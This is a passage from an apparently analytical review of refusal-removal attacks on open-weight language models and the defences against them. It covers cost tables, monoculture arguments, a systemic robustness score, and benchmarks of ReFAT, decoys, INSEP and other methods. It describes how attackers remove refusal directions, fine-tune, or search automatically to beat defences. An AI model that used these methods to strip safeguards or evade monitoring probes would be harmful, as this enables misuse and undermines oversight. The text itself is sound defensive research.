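The two sides seldom want to cover the same number of models, though. A hosting company may have to monitor 20, while a misuser needs only one. They also seldom develop the method themselves. Once someone has published a method that works on every model, everyone else has to do only the per-model work, c. Both sides also have alternatives that already work on many models without shared directions, since a misuser can fine-tune and an operator can install a text classifier. The table adds two more invented numbers, 5 hours to fine-tune a model and 2 hours to install a classifier.

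| Who | Cost without a shared method | Cost with a published shared method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator monitoring 20 models, no alternative | 2,020 hours | 20 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Misuser who needs one model, no alternative | 101 hours | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| Operator who can install a text classifier | 40 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Misuser who can fine-tune | 5 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |

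Measured in hours, the operator gains more than the misuser in both comparisons. But both gains shrink to a small fraction when compared with the alternatives, as the marginal-risk test requires. If developers made refusal directions less alike, misusers would switch to fine-tuning and operators to text classifiers, and neither would lose much. Operators would lose more where a probe works better than a classifier, as it may for detecting lies.

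The model also makes defenders look better off than they are by giving both sides the same c. A misuser can tell whether refusal removal worked by asking the language model a few questions. An operator who reuses a probe still has to test and recalibrate it on each new model. If this takes 10 hours per model, a published shared method still saves the operator 2,000 hours, but the operator has to spend 200 hours rather than 20.

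### What favours attackers

A model whose refusals have been removed is easy to copy. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who run existing tools to organisations with resources like those of a model's developer. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any single group, because a skilled team can remove a model's refusals once and ordinary users can then download the modified version.

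Copying also makes portability less important to most misusers. Suppose 1,000 people download a stripped model. If its maker had to develop a method for that model alone, the 101 hours of work come to about six minutes per user. With a shared method, the work takes one hour, or less than four seconds per user. Neither amount of work would deter anyone. Portability matters more for obscure models that nobody would spend 100 hours on, and for speed. A hundred hours is two and a half working weeks for one person, and defenders could use that delay to fix software flaws that a new model can find, though fine-tuning would shorten the delay too.

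A monitor, by contrast, works only where someone installs it. Kapoor and colleagues list three ways to run an open model: on one's own machine, on general-purpose rented computers, or through a company that specialises in hosting models. In all three cases, the developer doesn't see the requests. Specialised hosts know which models they run, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them. Cheaper monitors may persuade more hosts to watch for misuse, which would catch people who don't bother to look for an unmonitored host. Anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can still run the weights privately.

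Developers also can't force users to update weights that have already been released. The operator of a closed model can correct a weakness for every user at once. A correction to an open model works only if people adopt it, as Tse and colleagues point out, and a misuser has every reason to keep the old version. New removal methods will work on models already released, but new defences can protect only later models. Attackers therefore gain an advantage over time on any given model, even if defenders are better at research.

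Portability gives defenders one benefit that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. Before releasing a new model, a developer can try the common attack recipe on it with little effort and learn how easily others could remove its refusals. If every model needed its own attack, the developer would have to invent one first, and failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

### The monoculture argument

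Another concern is that similar models may all fail together. A monoculture is a field or region planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied this idea to computer security and argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a risk. If most computers run the same software, one flaw exposes most of them.

Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later found three flaws in its analysis, though he still considered monocultures dangerous (*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, 2010). First, computers with the same software differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, settings and updates. This is partly why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive because staff have to learn several systems, and one system secured by experts can be safer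 than two maintained by less expert staff. Third, a network with two kinds of software may be less safe than a uniform one, since an attacker can enter through whichever is weaker.

Deployed language models also differ in how they are set up, including their instructions, filters and further training. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to behave in more varied ways because they are easy to customise, which would reduce the harms of monoculture. That variety protects only people who use models in products, because someone who runs the weights on their own computer does so without the products' filters.

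*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) summarises a 2007 workshop on the US Air Force's plan to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. The participants concluded that uniformity protects against attacks on badly chosen settings, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully, but makes attacks on flaws in the software itself worse, because the computers share the same flaws.

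Both kinds of weakness have counterparts in language models. When fine-tuning accidentally removes refusals, the problem resembles a badly chosen setting, and a standard, well-tested procedure would help prevent it. Refusal also depends on a direction that is easy to find, which is closer to a design flaw. The common recipe exploits this flaw, and standardisation spreads it to more models.

The workshop's remedy for design flaws was artificial diversity. A computer can randomly rearrange a program's internal layout each time the program starts, without changing what it does, so that an attack written for one layout fails on another. This protection is only probabilistic, and it often turns a break-in into a crash. It also requires the layout to stay secret, which is impossible with open weights because anyone who downloads them can read every number. Randomly rotating a model's axes, as in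 the toy model's twin, would therefore not stop refusal removal.

### Can uniformity do harm without an attacker?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when nobody attacks it and nothing unexpected happens. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's next choice. Its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

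The table illustrates the result with invented numbers, which stand for the average quality of the candidate a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.00 | 8.60 |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 7.95 | 8.25 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and hire candidates of quality 8.00, although they would have got 8.25 if both had kept their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases exist under two fairly mild conditions on how the rankings err.

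Later work suggests that the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss for hiring markets of this kind and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, report that firms' free choices can at worst halve the total quality of hires, and usually reduce it by much less. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he is partly reassessing his own result.

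Hedden and Raghavan also examine the broader case against monoculture and find much of it weak. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one however many algorithms employers use. This weakens the common objection that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, because several independent judgements contain more information than one does. Even so, a single system could combine many algorithms and do at least as well as using them separately, if someone is willing to pay for it. They conclude that a quick comparison with farming isn't enough to settle whether monoculture is bad.

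The 2021 hiring paper's warning applies to open-weight models too, but some of its reassurance does not. In hiring, when one applicant is rejected, another gets the job. When an attack works on ten models instead of one, no comparable gain offsets the added harm. The paper's models of hiring also don't include anyone who studies the shared algorithm in order to break it. The 2021 result therefore supports diversity in security only by analogy, and the argument has to rest on evidence about attacks.

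The claim that models are too much alike depends on how often we would expect independent models to agree. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 percent of the others, with successes on those unrelated. Then they agree on all the easy questions and 52 percent of the hard ones, or 76 percent overall, even though neither model influenced the other.

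Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 451 models to about 12,000 harder ones. Once they allowed for the difficulty of the questions, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them shrank to noise, because the analysis attributed failures shared by all these models to the difficulty of the questions. The correlations reappeared when other developers' models were included. Researchers who count shared failures of refusal face the same problem, since some harmful requests may be hard for any model to recognise.

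### How many attacks does it take?

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure similarity by how models fail under attack. Their measure is the fewest distinct inputs that together compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models:

SAR = (fewest attacks that compromise a share of at least 1 − δ) / (number of models)

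SAR stands for systemic adversarial robustness, and δ is the share of models allowed to survive. A low score means a few attacks are enough to bring the surviving share down to δ or below. If no set of attacks can do this, the score is 1.

In three hypothetical pools of ten models, an attacker can compromise every model, so testing the models one at a time shows no difference between the pools. In pool A, one attack works on six models, another on three more and a third on the last. In pool B, one attack also works on six, but each of the other four needs its own. In pool C, every model needs its own attack.

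| Pool | Most models one attack compromises | SAR for 60% of models | SAR for 90% | SAR for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Pools A and B look equally vulnerable if we measure only how far a single attack spreads. Their vulnerability differs when the attacker wants to compromise more than six models.

The researchers first tried the measure on pools of 20 small image classifiers. Pools with more varied designs and training needed more attacks. When the researchers retrained one varied pool on labels from a single teacher model, it needed fewer attacks, although each classifier alone was about as robust as before.

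They then tested two pools of language models with 100 harmful requests. One pool had five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. They fine-tuned both pools by distillation, first on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| To compromise every model | Original pool | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
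|---|---|---|---|
| Six models: SAR | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| Six models: average number of attacks | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models: SAR | 0.676 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| Eight models: average number of attacks | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Both pools became easier to compromise. The six-model pool lost most of its robustness after distillation on Claude outputs, and the eight-model pool after distillation on DeepSeek outputs, so neither teacher was consistently more harmful to robustness. Half of the six-model pool was already easy to compromise before any distillation, taking only about 1.2 attacks on average.

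The score can fall because the models have come to share weaknesses, or because each has become weaker by itself, so that any attack works on more of them. In a separate pool of ten small models, SAR for 85 percent of the pool fell by 15.0 percent and average individual robustness by only 5.3 percent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take this as a sign of shared weaknesses. The comparison is suggestive, but it sets a count of attacks against a success rate, and a small change in one could produce a larger change in the other. The six-model pool also started from base models without safety training, and distillation may have made those models better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones.

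The scores are estimates too, and the true scores could be lower because the researchers' search may miss an attack that works on many models. Scores from pools of different sizes are also hard to compare, because the lowest possible score for a single attack is 1/6 in one pool and 1/8 in the other.

Most importantly, the study measures attacks through prompts, not whether the models' refusal directions became more alike or whether removing refusals became easier. For refusal removal, the same kind of count would depend heavily on what counts as an attack. Arditi and colleagues used one procedure on 13 models. Counting procedures would give 1/13, or 0.08, the lowest possible score, but counting vectors would give 13/13, or 1, because each model needed a new one. An attacker with the weights cares about the procedure, so 13 models with unrelated vectors can still be a monoculture.

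### Two threats that diversity affects differently

Diversity helps most when one attacker wants to compromise many models that other people have deployed. The attacker might look for wording that gets past the safeguards of many companies' chatbots, or exploit a flaw in a popular base model that reappears in products built on it. The attacker can't choose which model each company uses, so every model that resists the attack protects its own users. A high SAR is therefore valuable here even if every model has some weakness.

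Shared monitors can create the same problem for defenders. If 20 companies reuse one probe, an attacker who learns to evade it at one company may be able to evade it at all of them. Using several monitors helps only if they miss different harmful requests. Three monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful requests would together miss 0.1 percent if their errors were independent, but still 10 percent if they all missed the same ones.

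In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied when several classifiers trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. Retraining with different random choices can help when a mistake comes from chance in the training process, but all the classifiers are likely to share a mistake that comes from a gap in the data. If one kind of harmful request makes up one in 1,000 examples, a random set of 1,000 examples will contain none of them 37 percent of the time, and every monitor trained on that set may then miss such requests. With 3,000 examples, the chance of a gap falls to 5 percent. Companies that want independent monitors therefore need different or larger datasets, not just a different random start for each monitor.

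Someone who wants a model without refusals in order to misuse it poses another kind of threat, because they can choose the model. They need only one that is capable enough for the task and easy enough to strip of its refusals, so making models less alike can make things worse. Suppose that each capable enough model has a 20 percent chance of having a weakness that lets people remove its refusals easily. If the models are so alike that they all have the weakness or none does, the misuser succeeds 20 percent of the time. The table shows the misuser's chance of success if the weaknesses are independent.

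| Adequate models | At least one has the weakness | All have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.00001% |

Ten independent models will almost never all fail at once, which helps the companies that deploy them. But a misuser needs only one of them to fail, and now succeeds 89 percent of the time. Schneier's remark that attackers can enter a diverse network through its weakest part applies even more strongly here, because the misuser doesn't have to find that part inside someone else's system.

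For now, the chance of removing refusals from a typical open model is much closer to 100 percent than to 20 percent, so making models less alike would do little to help or hinder this kind of misuse. It would help defenders only if every model good enough for the misuser's purpose resisted removal. If nine out of ten developers made their models resistant, a misuser could still use the tenth developer's model.

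The number of adequate models depends on the task. Many open models can write a convincing scam message, but few can build a complete exploit for a modern browser. A handful of developers could therefore limit misuse in the most demanding tasks by making their strongest models hard to strip of their safeguards, even if smaller models remained easy to strip. They would have to do this before other models with the same abilities became available. A model released in 2026 will still be in circulation in 2030, so a defence that first works in 2028 can restrict misusers only in tasks that the earlier models can't do.

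## Can refusal be built so that the common recipe fails?

The common recipe for removing refusals works only under three conditions. A model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests must differ measurably, this difference must point along whatever controls refusal, and the model must have no other way to refuse once that direction is removed. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make each condition fail.

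### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and alike, which may be part of why refusal depends on such a narrow direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned three small chat models on extended refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4o wrote the extended refusals in response to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, explicitly refuses the request and briefly explains the ethical reasons.

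| Model | Ordinary refusals: share refused before and after removal | Extended refusals: share refused before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The ordinary models lost 78 to 80 percentage points, and the extended-refusal models lost at most 9.1. Removal also did more damage to the extended-refusal models. Between 1 and 11 percent of their responses became incoherent, while the ordinary models stayed fully coherent. Two of the three extended-refusal models also lost about 5 points on the MMLU knowledge test. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal has become more entangled with the models' other abilities. This helps the defender, since an attacker wants a model that still works.

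The damage may also have inflated the refusal figures, because the judge sorted responses only into safe and unsafe and could have counted some garbled replies as refusals. But at most 11 percent of responses were incoherent, far too few to explain the whole difference. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only one kind of attack and no model above 7 billion parameters.

### Practising refusal without the direction

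A model that can refuse without its refusal direction should lose little of its ability to refuse when an attacker removes that direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while the direction was absent from their activations. They recomputed the direction every few steps because it shifts as the model learns. Their method, ReFAT, lowered the attack's success rate from 53.3 to 10.4 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 85.6 to 21.1 percent in Mistral 7B and from 92.8 to 18.8 percent in Gemma 7B.

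*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, a method that removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training, with a new selection each time. Some training responses also begin with harmful text, so that the model learns to switch to refusing midway. After this training, attacks that removed the direction succeeded 0.2 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B, down from 92.5 percent, and never in Gemma 7B, down from 78.9 percent. In Llama 2 7B, they still succeeded 36.9 percent of the time.

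The protection has a price, as Xie and colleagues showed by varying the probability p that controls how often the direction disappears during training. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

| p | Removal succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5, while needless refusals keep rising above 0.5. This test used harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, so the model would refuse ordinary requests less often.

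Yu and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training and got good results, but when Xie and colleagues tried this within their own method, removing refusal succeeded 75.8 percent of the time. Small choices in training seem to matter a great deal.

A more basic worry is that both methods prepare a model to lose a direction computed from averages, and an attacker may find a different one. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested the released ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. Standard removal succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, but an attack that searched automatically for the best settings succeeded 85.3 percent of the time, nearly as often as on the undefended model (88.7 percent). The ReFAT model also answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest that sound alarming, 60.4 percent compared with 94.8 percent for the original.

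### Aliases and decoys

Another approach is to make the direction hard to find. Each layer of a language model adds numbers to the activations, which later layers take as input. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, or AMRA, Truong (2026) edits the weights so that a layer that would have added the refusal signal instead adds a small random vector, called an alias. Truong then corrects the later layers to respond to the alias as they did to the original signal.

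The correction is imperfect because most activations match the refusal signal only partly, and the edit adds noise to the rest. Truong measured the effect with a refusal score, where a higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse. Removal lowered Llama 3 8B's score from about 10 to 5.69 without aliases and to 7.85 with them. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from about 7 to −16.01 without aliases and to −1.31 with them, so the defence prevented most of the drop. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.2 to 33.6 percent, though Llama lost only 1.4 points.

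Decoy Direction Optimization, published in September 2026, leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a louder, false one. Muhamed and colleagues repurpose a few neurons (individual units within a layer) that contribute little to the model. Each neuron reads an activation's score a along the refusal direction and writes

s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

where u is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, s and β set the strength, and σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1. For large positive scores σ is close to 1, so the decoy grows with the square of the score. For negative scores it stays small.

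Suppose a decoy in the toy model simply adds the square of each request's refusal score to the middle number. The refused requests score 6.2 and 6.6, so their middle numbers rise by 41 on average. The answered requests score 1.2 and 1.6, so theirs rise by only 2. The difference in means changes from (3, 0, 4) to (3, 39, 4), which points 83 degrees away from the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on the overlap between the attacker's direction and the true one:

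overlap ≤ (refusal signal in the difference) / (length of the difference)

In the toy model this is 5 / 39.3, or 0.13, where 1 would mean that the attacker has found the exact direction.

Removal can still work when the estimate is misleading, because the combined difference includes the genuine one. In the toy model, erasing the whole combined difference would make the two groups' averages equal, including along the refusal direction. In Llama 3 8B, random decoys at right angles to the refusal direction lowered the success rate of removal only from 85.1 to 72.3 percent. Muhamed and colleagues lowered it to 1.8 percent by simulating the attack while optimising the decoys and favouring those that kept the model's answers the same after the attack.

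The optimised decoys kept the success rate of standard removal below 10 percent in six model families. Against the automated search that had defeated ReFAT, they limited attackers to an 18 percent success rate. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one data-centre processor, while training-based defences took 1 to 15 hours per run. Both kinds of defence need several runs to find good settings for a new model.

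An attacker may also remove several directions at once, which forces the defender to split the available strength among several decoys. If the total strength is B, k equal decoys can each have a strength of at most B/√k, so four decoys are each half as strong as a single one. When Muhamed and colleagues went from one group of decoys to four, the success rate rose from 10 to 27 percent for an attacker who removed one direction, but fell from 5 to 2 percent for one who removed sixteen. The defender therefore has to guess how many directions an attacker will remove.

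*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a related design that plants a false signal at one layer and cancels it at the next. With this defence, the lowest refusal rate an automated search could reach rose from an average of 16.25 percent to 71.75 percent across four Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The defence is weakest against attackers who estimate a single direction for the whole model.

### Making the two groups overlap

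INSEP, a method from researchers at JPMorgan, aims to leave nothing useful to estimate. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, score each activation along the difference in means and measure how well the scores separate harmful from benign requests:

d = (mean harmful score − mean benign score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of benign scores)

The variance is the average squared distance from a group's own mean. Here is the ratio for two invented sets of scores:

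| | Harmful scores | Benign scores | Squared gap | Sum of variances | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | (6 − 2)² = 16 | 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33 | 12 |
| Overlapping | 1, 4, 7 | 0, 3, 6 | (4 − 3)² = 1 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0.08 |

In the first row, any cut-off between 3 and 5 sorts every request correctly, but in the second row no cut-off does. Scaling all the scores by the same factor leaves d unchanged, so a model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations. It has to bring the averages together or spread out the scores within each group. Llama 3.2 1B did both during training. At one layer, the gap between the averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09, and the standard deviation within the groups rose from 0.39 to 1.33.

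A model could also lower d by losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests altogether, but then it could no longer refuse sensibly. Brugere and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of four terms:

loss = λ₁ · d/d₀ + λ₂ · refusal + λ₃ · compliance + λ₄ · recovery

Here d₀ is the ratio before training, and the λ's are weights. The refusal term grows when the model stops refusing what the original refused, and the compliance term grows when it stops answering what the original answered. The recovery term grows when the model fails to refuse after its reply has begun by agreeing. At each step, the researchers also pick the prompts that are currently easiest to separate, which forces the overlap to cover the most distinctive requests.

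A model that still refuses harmful requests must be able to tell them apart from harmless ones somehow. In the defended Llama 3.2 1B, the usual difference-in-means direction separated the two groups no better than chance (AUROC 0.488), but the best linear direction reached 0.999, so a probe could still recognise harmful requests.

An attacker could remove that better direction instead. Brugere and colleagues tried this and scored the model's responses for harm from 0 to 1. On the defended model, this attack scored 0.036, about the same as the usual attack's 0.032. On the undefended model, the two attacks scored 0.395 and 0.540, respectively. The direction already separates the groups in the first layer of the undefended model, so they conclude that it reflects what a prompt is about and doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

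### Comparing the defences

Most of these defences had been tested against few attacks other than those their inventors chose. According to Brugere and colleagues, no earlier study of a defence against refusal removal had tested more than one such attack, compared more than four rival defences or used more than five models. Their benchmark covers seven defences, five attacks and eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

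Besides INSEP, ReFAT and AMRA, the comparison includes ART, which trains a model against simulated refusal removal, and three broader safety methods. Representation rerouting (RR) diverts the internal states that lead to harmful output, latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares a model for harmful disturbances of its activations, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning. The comparison omits extended refusals, DeepRefusal and decoys.

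Four of the five attacks assume that the attacker holds the weights and can edit the model using sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The fifth assumes only that the attacker can write the first words of the model's reply. Brugere and colleagues combined the results into one score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The composite uses the lowest of the three behaviour measures, so a model that produces gibberish can't make up for it with a low over-refusal rate. For INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest behaviour measure was 0.936, and the model lost no MMLU accuracy. Its composite is therefore (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 ×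 1, or about 0.87.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, averaging the attacks | Composite, worst attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

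INSEP had the highest average composite on all eight models. Every other defence scored below the undefended model on at least two of them, with ART and LAT doing so on two and ReFAT on five. So most of the defences carry over to new models less reliably than the recipe they are meant to stop. Muhamed and colleagues also found that ReFAT blocked standard removal completely in Yi 1.5 9B but let it succeed more than half the time in Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B.

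INSEP's designers made this comparison and also chose the composite score. INSEP leads by so much on most models that a somewhat different formula would probably not change the winner. On Mistral 7B, however, it barely leads ART, 0.629 to 0.614, and if only the worst attack counts, RR beats INSEP, 0.581 to 0.559.

### Why a broken model can look safe

A model that produces gibberish can't give harmful instructions, so a harm classifier rates it as very safe. With AMRA, Gemma 2 2B had an average harm score of 0.007, but only 17 percent of its responses addressed the question, and its composite score was 0.083. LAT reduced the harm score of Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003 by making it refuse 86 percent of harmless requests. On six of the eight models, another defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but each time that defence had damaged the model.

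INSEP can fail this way too. When Brugere and colleagues left out the term that preserves answers to harmless requests, average harm fell further, but the share of coherent responses dropped from 100 to 59 percent. Judged by harm scores alone, this version would have looked better than the full one.

This also helps explain why AMRA did well in Truong's tests and badly in the benchmark. Truong searched for good settings for each of two models, then measured refusal under one attack. Brugere and colleagues used fixed default settings on other models and also checked whether the responses made sense. On Qwen 2.5 7B, AMRA's harm averaged only 0.063, but 54 percent of its responses were coherent.

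When they gave five of the defences 100 tuning trials each on that model, AMRA's composite score rose from 0.416 to 0.743. The aliases seem to hide refusal as intended but disrupt the model when the settings don't suit it. Truong's own results for Gemma and mathematics suggest the same. INSEP still scored highest after tuning. Its three selected versions scored 0.81 to 0.95, while the best rival, a version of RR, scored 0.76. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

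### Stronger attackers

The benchmark leaves out harmful fine-tuning, which doesn't need a refusal direction. In a small check on Llama 3.2 1B, harm after brief harmful fine-tuning was 0.727 in the undefended model and 0.717 with INSEP. The seven defences ranged from 0.705 to 0.790, and four were worse than no defence. Someone facing a model hardened against the common recipe can therefore use fine-tuning instead.

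Brugere and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who uses optimisation to search the defended model for a new direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues had found such directions in ordinary models without relying on averages. INSEP reduces separation along one direction at a time. Its designers say reducing it along several at once looks feasible but is untested.

In one test, the attacker could take measurements at more places in the prompt than INSEP had been trained for. Worst-case harm in Llama 3.2 1B was then 0.328, compared with 0.795 without a defence. Training INSEP on those extra places lowered it to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. In another test, the attacker estimated the direction from prompts unlike those in INSEP's training data, and harm stayed at 0.033.

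In the decoy study, the attacker could also measure the defended Llama 3 8B again after each removal. Muhamed and colleagues compared their decoys with ReFAT, RR and RepBend, which reshapes a model's internal representations during training. The table gives the attacker's highest success rate over eight rounds and the model's last-round score on a conversation test marked out of 10. The original model scored 7.89 before any attack.

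| Defence | Highest success rate | Conversation score after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| RepBend | 58% | 6.17 |
| ReFAT | 60% | 4.01 |
| Decoys | 65% | 5.82 |
| RR | 75% | 5.90 |

These four defences work on different principles, yet the same persistent attacker got past each of them more than half the time. The attacks also made the model worse, especially under ReFAT. None of these studies ran the same test on INSEP, so its lead in the benchmark doesn't show that it would resist this attacker better.

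### Spoiling what the attacker gets

Another kind of defence lets attackers remove refusals but makes the resulting model unreliable. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft simulates refusal removal during training and teaches the model to respond to it by giving fluent answers that contain a critical error. Unless its refusals are removed, the released model should refuse and answer as before.

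An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that training can make a behaviour appear almost only after an attack. A Qwen 3 14B model that learned the phrase while the removal attack was simulated produced it in 0.55 percent of responses before a real attack and 99.98 percent afterwards. A model that learned the phrase in the ordinary way produced it in 78 percent of responses before the attack and almost never afterwards.

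Russinovich applied the full defence to eight models and tested them on hazardous requests about chemistry and biology. In seven of them, an automated judge found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90 percent of the stripped model's answers, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in stripped models without the defence. An attacker can't easily tell the correct answers from the flawed ones, though comparing many answers to the same request sometimes recovers correct content. On Qwen 3 14B, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the tested prompts, and the rate was considerably higher on some other models.

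The false answers could be dangerous if someone acts on them, and Russinovich warns that using the approach safely would require stricter control of their content than the study achieved. The approach also does little against people who can check answers independently, or for subjects where trying a wrong answer has no consequences.

### What can stay secret?

Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key. Muhamed and colleagues accordingly assume that the attacker knows a model contains decoys. Random aliases and decoys can differ from model to model, as keys do, but the later layers must be able to interpret an alias, so the developer has to release the information needed to read it along with the weights. An attacker may still have trouble finding that information.

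Making the attack harder still has some value. Muhamed and colleagues tried to find and disable the planted neurons without access to the original model. They recovered only part of the attack's success, because the decoys had also corrupted the estimate used in the search. The decoys have limited the methods tried so far, but a better search might still find them.

The unprotected original is the only thing a developer can really keep secret. Anyone who has it can apply the common recipe to it and ignore the hardened version. Truong therefore intends AMRA only for models whose weights have never been public, and Russinovich says that a public clean copy defeats Fool's Gold completely. In practice, a public clean copy also defeats every other defence here.

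Hardened models may also differ less than they appear to. Muhamed and colleagues tried 14 other ways of editing a model after training, including one that rotates its refusal direction. Removing refusal still worked 68 percent of the time once the attacker measured the direction again. As with the turned toy model, changing the direction doesn't help if the attacker can find the new one with the same procedure.

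If ten developers all adopted INSEP with their own training data, their models' activations would differ, but a method that defeated INSEP in one model would probably work on the rest. The monoculture research uses a measure of attacks needed per model, and the score for compromising all ten could be as low as 1/10. If half the developers used decoys instead, and no single method defeated both designs, the score would rise to at least 2/10. An attacker who needs only one model could still choose whichever design was easier to defeat.

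In the benchmark, different designs had different weaknesses. LAT nearly stopped two of the attacks, with average harm of 0.003 and 0.043, but two others reached 0.44 and 0.51. For every defence except INSEP, the automated search was the strongest attack on more models than any other method. INSEP's worst attack was usually one that removes many local directions. This variety would be a real obstacle to an attacker who had to choose one method in advance, but attackers with the weights on their own machine can try all five and keep the best result. Where Brugere and colleagues compared running times, the automated search was the slowest method, taking 4 to 21 times as long as the simplest. Once someone has packaged the methods together, attackers facing a greater variety of defences need more computing time but little extra skill.

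## Would less standard representations be harder to audit?

Defences against refusal removal make some of a model's internal signals harder to find. Auditors rely on such signals being easy to find, whether they work for a government institute, an outside evaluator or a company that hosts open models. The suspected trade-off between resistance and auditing rests on an argument with two steps:

1. The common recipe and a simple probe both rely on a line that separates harmful from harmless requests, so they use the same signal.
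2. A defence that hides this signal from the recipe also hides it from the probe.

The first step is doubtful because many lines can separate the same two groups, and a model may use only some of them to decide whether to refuse. The second step fails if a defence can disrupt one line while leaving another readable.

### Refusing and recognising harm

A model might represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the user's request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but its activations just before the reply were closer to those for other answered requests. The activations at the first position thus seem to reflect whether the request is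 harmful, and those at the second whether the model will answer it.

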